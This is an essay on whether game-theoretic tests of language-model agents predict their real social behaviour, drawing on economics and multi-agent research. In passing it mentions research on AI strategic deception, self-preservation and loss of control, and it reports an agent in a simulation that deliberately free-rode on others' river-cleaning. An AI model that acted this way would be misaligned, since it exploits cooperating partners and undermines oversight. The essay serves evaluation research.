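# Do game-theoretic tests predict how AI agents behave socially?

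## Games as measuring instruments, and what makes them valid

In game-theoretic testing, researchers have an AI system play small games with stated payoffs and infer from its moves how it behaves towards others. The players today are mostly language-model agents. A language model, which is a program that answers text with text, becomes an agent when a second program describes its situation to it, converts its answers into actions and reports the results back. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes the model in such a system as the central controller and reviews many studies that put these agents into dilemmas, auctions, poker and negotiations.

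In a game-theoretic test, the tester writes the game's rules and payoffs into a prompt, the model answers with a move, and a parser (a few lines of code that pick the move out of the answer) records it. In a repeated game, the next prompt also includes the history so far. The result is often a cooperation rate, the share of an agent's choices that are cooperative. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) also reports one-shot cooperation, the rate at which two agents cooperate when they first meet, know nothing about each other and expect never to meet again.

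An agent's score in a game may not predict its behavior outside the game. In open-ended settings, such as managing a shared computing budget or haggling with a supplier for a week, the agent has no payoff table or short list of actions, and it has to work out for itself what would count as cooperating.

### The games

Most of the games are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran it as an experiment in early 1950. They had colleagues play a hundred rounds, and Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners. The payoffs below come from *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures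 of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), which used them with language models. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for Column. If both defect, each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. A matrix game is a game that such a table fully describes, whether the players meet once or many times.

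Two standard concepts describe this failure. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one in the table. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by defecting, and when one player exploits the other, the exploited player gains 1 by defecting too. A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal, and so are both outcomes in which one player exploits the other, because the exploiter already has 5 and would lose by any change. Self-interest leads the players to mutual defection, the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto optimal.

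A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game, possibly with many players, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. In the public goods game, each of *n* players holds a sum of money and decides whether to put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *m*, larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With four players, 10 units each and *m* = 2, everyone ends with 20 if all contribute and 10 if none do. If three contribute and one free-rides, the free-rider ends with 25 and the contributors with 15 each.

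In the common-pool resource game, players take instead of give, drawing on a shared stock that shrinks as they use it. Garrett Hardin's 1968 example is a pasture open to all. Each herdsman gets all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture.

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their proposed shares, and if the other player rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces this finding to the first ultimatum game experiment, by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982.

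All of these games reduce cooperation to a single labelled choice. Joel Leibo and colleagues dropped that simplification in their sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating takes a long series of small actions.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, defecting today can cost something tomorrow. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another, and that the partner plays a strategy with the name Grim: it cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates with Grim earns 3 in every round that takes place, for an expected total of

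3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once earns 5 in the first round. From then on the partner defects, the best reply to that is to defect as well, and each further round brings 1:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first total is at least as large as the second when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. So a purely selfish player facing Grim does equally well by cooperating or defecting when the chance of another round is 50%, and does better by cooperating when the chance is higher.

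The threshold applies only to that partner. Against someone who always cooperates or someone who always defects, defecting earns more at every δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the general form of the condition and a stricter one, for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play Grim or always defect. With the payoffs above, the stricter threshold is 0.6. Neither condition determines what people do. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, with 2,415 subjects, people opened their seventh repeated game by cooperating 49% of the time where the first condition held and 14% of the time where it failed. Some groups cooperated little even when both conditions held.

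Selfish players have no reason to cooperate in a game with a known last round. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so they defect there. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Interpreting a cooperation rate therefore depends on the horizon, meaning how long the interaction lasts, and on what the players know about it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to correct an error of this kind. Their first release compared the models' play with constant defection, which is the prediction for a game with a known end, but their prompts had shown only the current round number and not the game's length. Cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 would look like a striking departure from self-interest if the models had known when the game would end, but a selfish player who expects the game to continue might well produce them.

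A high cooperation rate in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence that an agent would give anything up for a partner. A single round with a stranger tests that better, but it leaves out reciprocity, which is much of what people want from a colleague or trading partner.

### Why testers use games, and what rests on the scores

Running games with models takes few resources. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of arrangements that might sustain cooperation, collected 8,586 decisions per model and more than 50,000 in all. By comparison, the 15 papers behind Dal Bó and Fréchette's figures contain 157,170 decisions by human subjects, from more than twenty years of work.

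Games are also easy to repeat with one thing changed. A tester can change only the payoffs, or only the framing, which is the story and wording around them. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends FAIRGAME, a testing framework that lets researchers compare models across payoff structures, languages and assigned personalities. Another benchmark, described in the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), covers 144 different two-by-two games. Testers can compare the results for each game with an equilibrium from theory and a typical human score from the human experiments.

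Feng and colleagues warn that the classic games may well be in the models' training text, in which case a model can reproduce a familiar answer without working anything out. They also warn that answers shift with the wording of the instructions. *CoopEval* points out that a game with partly shared interests has no independent measure of how well an agent plays, only its results relative to some population of other agents. An average payoff therefore reflects the pool of opponents as much as the model.

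AI test scores in general now inform consequential decisions. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, a classification that brings developers extra obligations. It also notes that organisations use test scores to decide where to spend resources and what to train for next. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that need assessment (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). None of these examples depends on a cooperation rate, and game scores inform such decisions, if at all, as one kind of behavioural evidence among many.

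A separate line of research uses the same games to find out whether models can stand in for human subjects. John Horton proposed this in 2023 and replicated several classic results of behavioural economics with simulated participants. Sun and colleagues treat this use separately from testing models as players. A stand-in is judged by how closely it resembles people, so a model that rejects low ultimatum offers about as often as people do is a good one, regardless of how it would behave as an agent. A test meant to predict the behaviour of AI agents is judged by how well a model's scores predict what that model does later. Those scores could be good predictors even if the model plays nothing like a person, while a model that closely matches human averages could still behave quite differently when working as an agent.

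### From a move to a forecast

In psychological testing theory, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same cooperation rate can be good evidence that a model will cooperate in another Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs, but poor evidence that it will share a server fairly. Salaudeen and colleagues state the general rule that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

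*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the measurement theorist Michael Kane's standard way of laying out the gap. Kane treats validation as an argument with a chain of inferences, from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, then to the real domain, and finally to a decision. For games, the chain runs from choices to a score, then to a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way across situations), and then to conduct elsewhere.

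Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is named after, and it bears on the first two steps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a basic failure of validity in their own data. They had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), some models returned empty answers under the cap, and the parsers filled in a fixed move without flagging it. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves were filled in this way, so a score based on them partly measures the length of a model's answers.

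A model's score can mislead about its disposition even when every recorded move is genuine. *CoopEval* prompts each model to maximise its own total points. That suits a study of which arrangements make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, but a model that finds the profitable strategy and follows this instruction might not cooperate without it. A model may also defect without being selfish because it misread the payoff table. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* guards against this by questioning each model after every match about the rules, the state of play and the opponent's behaviour.

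Convergent validity, whether different tests of the same property agree, is a check on that same step. If a disposition to cooperate exists and two games both measure it, models that score high on one should score high on the other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this check on 56 benchmarks with 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. For bias, and for refusal of harmful requests, the correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative. A concept like bias may have several unrelated parts, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests were badly built. But if it does have unrelated parts, a single score cannot adequately summarize it.

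In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The benchmarks were all single-turn tasks and included no repeated games, but the result still matters for comparing games. Two matrix games share a format if the model reads a paragraph of rules and answers with one letter in both. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence of a disposition than agreement between a matrix game and, say, a long negotiation in plain language.

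Predictive and external validity concern the last step, from disposition to conduct elsewhere. Predictive validity is whether a test score forecasts behaviour measured separately. Dal Bó and Fréchette's data show how a forecast can fail even when the game stays the same. Their estimates for one set of payoffs imply that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases people's cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in the first repeated game they play. By the seventh game, the same change increases it from 30% to 69%. An experimenter who stopped after one game would have concluded that the prospect of future rounds hardly matters to people, and would have greatly underestimated its effect in later games. A test that starts every game from a blank history cannot show whether agents that keep a memory of past dealings change in a similar way.

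External validity is the broader question of whether a finding holds outside the conditions of the study. Uuk and colleagues used three raters and a fixed list of questions to rate 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. No study rated high for external validity. These ratings concern study designs, cover systems up to mid-2025, and don't show that the findings fail in deployment. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically enough. Cooperation is easier to test realistically, because letting two agents divide a real but modest budget endangers nobody. Pechon-Elkins and Chun explicitly do not claim that play in their games carries over to unstructured social interaction.

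A tester could try to forecast an agent's behavior from its game results without inferring a disposition. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims that rest directly on a measurement from claims that depend on an unobservable construct, and a forecast can be of the first kind. The tester would measure many models in a game and in a realistic task, then check whether the results correlate, much as economists have compared people's laboratory play with what they do in the field. A strong correlation would be useful even if nobody could explain it, but it would support forecasts only for tasks like the one in the comparison. Developers keep putting agents into settings that no such comparison has covered. To forecast behavior there, a tester needs some reason to think that the same tendency affects behavior in both the game and the new setting.

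## What a payoff table leaves out

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single move, and the agent can read its payoffs in the prompt. An agent that shares a computing budget with others for a month makes thousands of small choices, and it may cooperate over the month even though no single choice counts as cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, criticize matrix games for missing this difference. They treat cooperation as a property of a policy, meaning an agent's whole rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and a policy can be more or less cooperative. In these longer interactions, an agent can also see what its partner has started to do before committing itself, although it usually sees only part of the situation.

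The missing detail can also make cooperation easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lakeside owner who decides each month how much fertiliser to use, after seeing what her neighbours have done and how the lake has responded. She can cut back a little and wait to see whether the others follow, which a player with one move and two options cannot do.

### Recovering a table from a richer world

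Nobody writes down the payoffs in such a world, so Leibo and colleagues needed another way to find out whether it contains a social dilemma. They started from the four payoffs of a symmetric two-player game. R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

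1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

They call T > R greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S fear, because a player who expects defection does better by defecting too. Combinations of greed and fear correspond to three well-known games. The payoffs below for Chicken and Stag Hunt are theirs, and those for the Prisoner's Dilemma come from Pechon-Elkins and Chun.

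| Game | R | T | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

In Gathering, one of their worlds, two agents collect apples on a grid for a point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the grid for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only benefit of firing is having the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone.

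To estimate a payoff table for this world, Leibo and colleagues first trained agents by trial and error in many versions of the grid, with plentiful or scarce apples and short or long removals. They then sorted the trained policies by a behavioural measure, in this case how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. Agents from grids with plentiful apples and short removals fired little and served as the cooperators, while agents from grids with scarce apples and long removals fired a lot and served as the defectors. The researchers then ran matches of 1,000 steps each between two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each, until the average scores settled. Finally, they checked those averages, which are estimates of R, P, T and S for a given version of the grid, against the four conditions.

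Most of the versions that passed were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Fear was present because two aggressive agents keep knocking each other out, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets any. The result depends partly on the cutoffs the researcher uses to classify policies as aggressive or peaceful. A policy that fires moderately often may fit neither group, which leaves it out of the table.

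In a second world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and a capture earns a larger reward when both wolves are nearby. Different versions of Wolfpack produced all three games in the table above. A theorist who worked only with matrices could therefore describe some versions of Gathering and some of Wolfpack as the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and would expect similar behaviour in both.

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that agents with larger neural networks, and so more capacity to learn complicated behaviour, defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The difference in Gathering appeared at every level of scarcity. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. Adjusting the four payoffs in a table can't represent these differences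 in difficulty.

A higher chance of future rounds makes cooperation more attractive against a partner who plays Grim. But in both of these worlds, patient agents, meaning those that gave more weight to future rewards, defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because an agent that attacks a rival benefits only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic for Grim, which concerns future meetings and not the later part of a single one. But a tester who knew only that an agent was patient could not predict whether that would make it more likely to cooperate or to defect.

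These agents had tiny networks and learned everything from scratch, so the particular results may not carry over to language models, which start with many more skills. But the distinction between choosing to cooperate and being able to do so still applies. A model might answer "cooperate" in every matrix game and then fail to keep a shared server usable because it loses track of what the other agents are running. Another might leave its partners alone only because it isn't yet good enough to exploit them, so a more capable successor could behave quite differently.

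Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, ran a similar check with language models in groups of five. A matrix becomes unwieldy with that many players, so they used a Schelling diagram, as *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) had done for the same purpose. The diagram plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate. All five agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. Each agent's prompt said it cared either about the whole group or only about its own score, and the number of group-minded agents ranged from none to five.

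One of their worlds is an orchard where apples regrow more slowly as agents pick more of them. Agents earned more by defecting however many others cooperated, so both greed and fear were present. In the other world, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. A lone cleaner earned more than agents did when everyone was selfish, because some apples grew. Only greed was present, which puts this world closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who read only that cleaners give something up and everyone benefits would probably have taken it for an ordinary public goods game, in which an agent never gains by contributing.

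The roles in this check were assigned by prompts, though, and the selfish prompt did not forbid cleaning. The diagram therefore compares agents given different instructions, some of whom may have behaved much alike. The definitions also assume that every player is in the same position. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that real agents, such as a buyer and a supplier, usually differ in what they can do, see and gain.

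An agent in an open-ended setting must also notice that there is a dilemma. In the river world, an agent sees only its own score and the squares around it, and Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook how much of their harvest they owe to others' cleaning. One agent stayed out of the river for a whole trial and wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup", so it was free-riding deliberately. An agent that overlooked the cleaning might also stay among the apples, but without noticing the dilemma. A matrix game with the payoffs in the prompt can detect only deliberate free-riding.

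### Why payoffs do not settle behaviour

Even a perfectly accurate table does not determine what selfish players will do once the game repeats, a result known as the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a general version. If two players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs can result from some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1 point a round, because a player can always get at least that by defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in that fraction of rounds.

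Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. Suppose Row and Column both cooperate for two rounds, and in the third Row defects while Column cooperates. They repeat this cycle, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. Row averages (3 + 3 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.67 a round and Column averages (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2, which is still twice what permanent defection would bring. If the chance of another round is at least 0.75, neither player gains by leaving the cycle. A tester would record a cooperation rate of 67% for Row and 100% for Column, although the two are equally selfish and face the same payoffs.

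The threat sustaining this cycle is credible because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round. *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) gives this condition for the simpler form of the theorem. A known last round doesn't necessarily narrow the range of outcomes either. The argument that cooperation unravels from the end requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and selfish. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long enough game, slight doubt about the other player's payoffs restores approximately the whole range.

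Players need something other than the payoffs to choose among the equilibria, such as a norm, a conversation or their history with each other. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) adds the physical surroundings, since people who share a space can use a landmark to settle who does what. The paper also cites studies of long-lasting fisheries, where the rules mostly govern where, when and how people fish rather than how much they take. In the usual common-pool game, a player decides only how much to take.

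These omissions limit what anyone can deduce from payoffs, but game scores may still predict behavior. A language model may have learned in training to open generously and forgive lapses. If it does this everywhere, a repeated game could reveal the habit. But a bare prompt gives the model little else to go on, while at work it would encounter workplace rules, messages and past disputes, any of which might lead it to behave differently.

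### When the partner is a copy

A payoff table also omits who the partner is. Testers often use self-play, in which all the agents are copies of one model, and a copy may well reason its way to the same answer. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the partner's expects:

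- from cooperating, 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from defecting, 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

A causal reasoner rejects treating the agent's choice as evidence of the partner's, because nothing the agent does can change what the partner chooses. If the partner cooperates with some fixed probability *q*, the expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting, which is higher for every *q*. Lewis (1979) took this side in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, holding that defecting is rational even if the players are certain to choose alike.

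The disagreement can arise even when the players are far from perfect copies of each other. In Lewis's version, a player who defects takes a thousand dollars, and a player who cooperates gives the partner a million. The same calculation puts the threshold at 0.5005, so the partner's choice needs to match one's own only slightly more often than chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each view still has committed defenders.

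Cooperation in self-play therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model may be generous, in which case it would probably also cooperate with another company's agent, or it may cooperate only because its partner is a copy, a reason that wouldn't apply to such an agent. A shared design also doesn't guarantee a high *p*. Lewis notes that two players who both tend to choose at random are poor predictors of each other's choices, and language models usually generate their answers with some randomness. Experiments are needed to find out whether models cooperate more with their own copies.

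### Matching a situation to a game

Before using a game score as a forecast, someone has to decide which game the new situation resembles. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, found this matching hard when they tried to build a test from realistic stories. They paid crowdworkers to write scenarios with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Numerical payoffs had proved awkward, so they asked the workers to explain in words why both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, why each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and why one side's gain from defecting comes at the other's expense.

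After several rounds of improving the instructions, 34 of the 80 scenarios were still rejected. Many were really Chicken or Stag Hunt, and others were too hard to follow. The task was much easier when one party only had to choose a punishment for a broken agreement, and 5 of those 99 scenarios were rejected.

They also had text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, write 400 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Three contractors checked each one, and the majority rejected 264. The contractors were also unreliable judges. Chan and colleagues answered the same questions for 20 of these scenarios and disagreed with the majority on at least one question in 17 of them.

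Current models would very likely write better scenarios. But the contractors were people, they had regular feedback on their mistakes, and each story they judged was meant to depict a particular game. A real dispute over a shared server has no intended game to check an answer against. Mistaking one game for another also matters because the same disposition leads to different moves in each. A selfish agent that trusts its partner will cooperate in a Stag Hunt and defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a tester who confuses the two will make a bad forecast even from an accurate score.

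### What a simple game can establish

Social psychologists once tried to make their experiments resemble life, with actors, sets and scripts. Hertz and colleagues generally favour richer worlds, but they note that other laboratories had trouble replicating these experiments, that actors could influence participants in subtle ways, and that a single data point might take a great deal of work. Many studies also used their own outcome measures, which made the results hard to pool. Matrix games avoid much of this because two laboratories can run the same table. Even a failed prediction from theory can be useful. Fehr and Schmidt, for instance, assumed that people dislike unequal payoffs and worked out how this changes the best move in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

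The stronger argument for simple games is that they isolate one mechanism. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, also criticise matrix games, but they agree that artificial experiments allow controlled variation and help to rule out other causes. If a tester changes only the stated chance of another round, from 10% to 90%, and a model cooperates far more, that is good evidence that the prospect of future dealings affects the model's choices. In a month-long simulation, the same rise might come from a friendlier partner or a lucky start. A simple game can reveal something true about the model without resembling an office, even if the model would behave quite differently in one.

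Leibo and colleagues accept part of this defence. They write that realism is not a virtue in itself, and that the simpler model would be preferable if their worlds had led to the same conclusions as matrix games. Their objection rests on the different results they got in Gathering and Wolfpack. They found this difference by changing one thing at a time in a toy world of apples and beams, which is also unlike an office.

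A matrix game can support a claim about a mechanism, for example that a model cooperates less after its partner defects. It can also refute a general claim, such as a developer's statement that a model never exploits a trusting partner. One game in which the model reliably does so is enough, provided it understood the rules.

The defence does not justify using cooperation rates in a game to predict rates elsewhere. A model that cooperates in 90% of rounds may not share a server fairly 90% of the time, and may not even share it more fairly than a model that cooperates in 70%. The same mechanism may operate in both settings, but the instructions, the other agents or the model's own competence may have more effect on how it behaves on the server.

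## Whether laboratory games predict what people do elsewhere

Economists have played these games with people since the 1980s, and some have tested whether people's choices in the games predict their behavior outside the laboratory. They mostly treat the games as measures of social preferences, meaning how much a person cares about what others get and about fair treatment. Two more games common in this work are the dictator game and the trust game. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum and the other simply receives a share. In the trust game, the first player sends money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (often by three), and the second player decides how much to send back.

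### Why people may act differently outside the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, started a long dispute with a simple model. A person *i* chooses an action *a*, and the utility from it is

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

W is the effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the action and the stakes, *v*. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. M also depends on the stakes, because a selfish choice usually does more harm when more money is involved. The other influences on M are *n*, the strength of the social norm or law against the action, and *s*, how closely others are watching.

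Suppose a player can keep $10 or share it equally, and gains one unit of utility from each dollar. Keeping everything brings 5 more units than sharing. If moral discomfort at keeping everything subtracts 3 units in private and 6 in front of an experimenter, the player will share in the laboratory and keep the money in private, even though their preferences are the same in both places.

Levitt and List argue that the laboratory changes each part of M and W. As evidence that scrutiny matters, they cite a dictator game in which 22 of 48 people gave at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 12 of 77 did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Other experiments cast doubt on this result. Raising the stakes from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% in one experiment, while another found no visible difference between $10 and $40.

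Players also bring their own norms to the game. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, the Orma recognised the public goods game as similar to the *harambee*, a collection among households for a road or a school, and gave generously. The experimenter had not mentioned the *harambee* and could not have stopped them from thinking of it.

Laboratory games also allow only a few actions, and the choice of actions affects what people do. People who may give away part of their $10 often do so, but they give little if the rules also let them take up to $10 from the other player. The games are also short, and behavior can change over a longer period. In a field experiment, workers who received an unexpected gift from their employer worked harder than the others for the first few hours, but no harder over the following days.

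In List's study of sports-card dealers, dealers in the laboratory gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though no rule required it. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know about the experiment. When these dealers thought the buyer couldn't have the card graded, or didn't expect to see the buyer again, quality had little relationship to price. They provided high quality only when their reputation was at risk.

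The laboratory can understate generosity too. It usually pairs anonymous strangers who cannot talk, and people are often much kinder to relatives and friends.

Most of these findings are about averages, but a predictive test has to rank individuals correctly. If everyone gave half as much outside the laboratory, the games would overstate generosity but still rank people perfectly. Researchers have to observe the same people in both settings to find out whether the rankings match.

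### Following the same people out of the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared behaviour in several games with several field behaviours. An earlier version of the paper (2015) describes the set-up in detail. The 363 participants, mostly current and former London students, came to a laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day they filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second they played seven one-shot games for real money: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a four-player public goods game.

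On the third day, the participants did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, a research assistant approached each of them with one of five requests. The table leaves out people with missing data.

| Request | People | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% helped |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% lent it |
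| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% gave |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% gave |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% gave |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight decisions from the games with these five behaviours and with a sixth measure that pooled the three kinds of donation. One of the 48 correlations was statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The published version has 40 correlations. One was significant, and none were after a correction for the number of tests, according to LSE's *Learning about pro-social behaviours out of the lab*. The game decisions were slightly more closely related to the questionnaire about past behaviour. Three of the eight correlated significantly with its total score, all at 0.2 or below.

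Different game decisions did correlate with one another. Of 48 correlations, 32 were significant and six were above 0.4. This could reflect a common disposition, but it could also reflect the shared format, since the participants made all these decisions in one session, on a computer, by dividing small sums. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format can produce agreement between AI benchmarks too.

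The individual comparisons were small, and with 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be significant only about one time in six. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, so there was little variation for a game to predict. Still, if all the true correlations had been 0.14, one would expect several of the 48 results to be significant, but only one was.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also pooled earlier studies that had compared games with field behaviour. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that 39.7% of the correlations in this meta-analysis were statistically significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. Chance would produce far fewer significant results, so the games probably predict something. But a correlation of 0.14 means that one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The true average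 may be lower, because researchers are more likely to write up and publish positive results.

Other psychological measures do not necessarily predict behaviour better than games. Wang and Navarro-Martinez gave their participants questionnaires on personality and empathy, and no scale had a correlation above 0.15 with either of two field behaviours.

### Camerer's reply and two favourable cases

Colin Camerer answered Levitt and List in a 2011 paper on the "promise and success" of generalising from the laboratory. He argued that experiments contribute to general knowledge of how incentives, rules and information affect behaviour, so a laboratory study need not resemble a particular field setting. He also argued that experimenters use student subjects and low stakes out of habit and can change both, and that laboratory and field results agree well when the laboratory design closely matches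 the field setting.

Camerer's first argument is a good defence of experiments that test a theory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to forecast what a particular person will do. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also dispute his claim that most experimental economists attach no special importance to external validity. In their experience, few economists in the field would be comfortable studying only how people play games. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that strong conclusions would require more field experiments connecting the laboratory with natural settings.

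The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) now defends the laboratory against economists who think field experiments have replaced it. He argues that lab and field experiments estimate different quantities and that researchers should not treat them as rival measurements of the same thing. For example, a dictator game may show how much the price of giving affects what people give in that game, without showing how a tax break on donations would affect giving.

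Fehr and Leibbrandt's 2011 study of Brazilian fishermen is one of the studies in which a game predicted behaviour elsewhere. The fishermen lived off a shared lake, where catching very young animals reduces everyone's later catch. Those who contributed more in a public goods game used equipment that let more of the small animals escape. More patient fishermen also exploited the lake less. Patience did not predict contributions in the game, which makes sense because the game had no later catch to protect. A tester who used only the game would therefore have missed patience, one of the two traits that predicted how the fishermen used the lake.

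Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used a public goods game to measure each group's share of conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share had forests in better condition, and their members spent more time on patrols against overuse. This supports using the game to make forecasts about groups, but not to predict which member of a group would skip a patrol.

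### Shared payoffs or shared circumstances

Both of these studies compared a public goods game with a real shared resource. That similarity in structure may explain why the games predicted behaviour, but other cases count against this explanation. In the London experiment, the public goods game did not predict giving to the environmental charity, which was also a contribution to a public good. Levitt and List cite a study that found little correlation between altruism in a public goods game and gifts to a real tree-planting organisation. They also describe a dining game in which students were reluctant to impose costs on others, but students from the same population showed no sign of cooperation in a restaurant that posed a similar dilemma.

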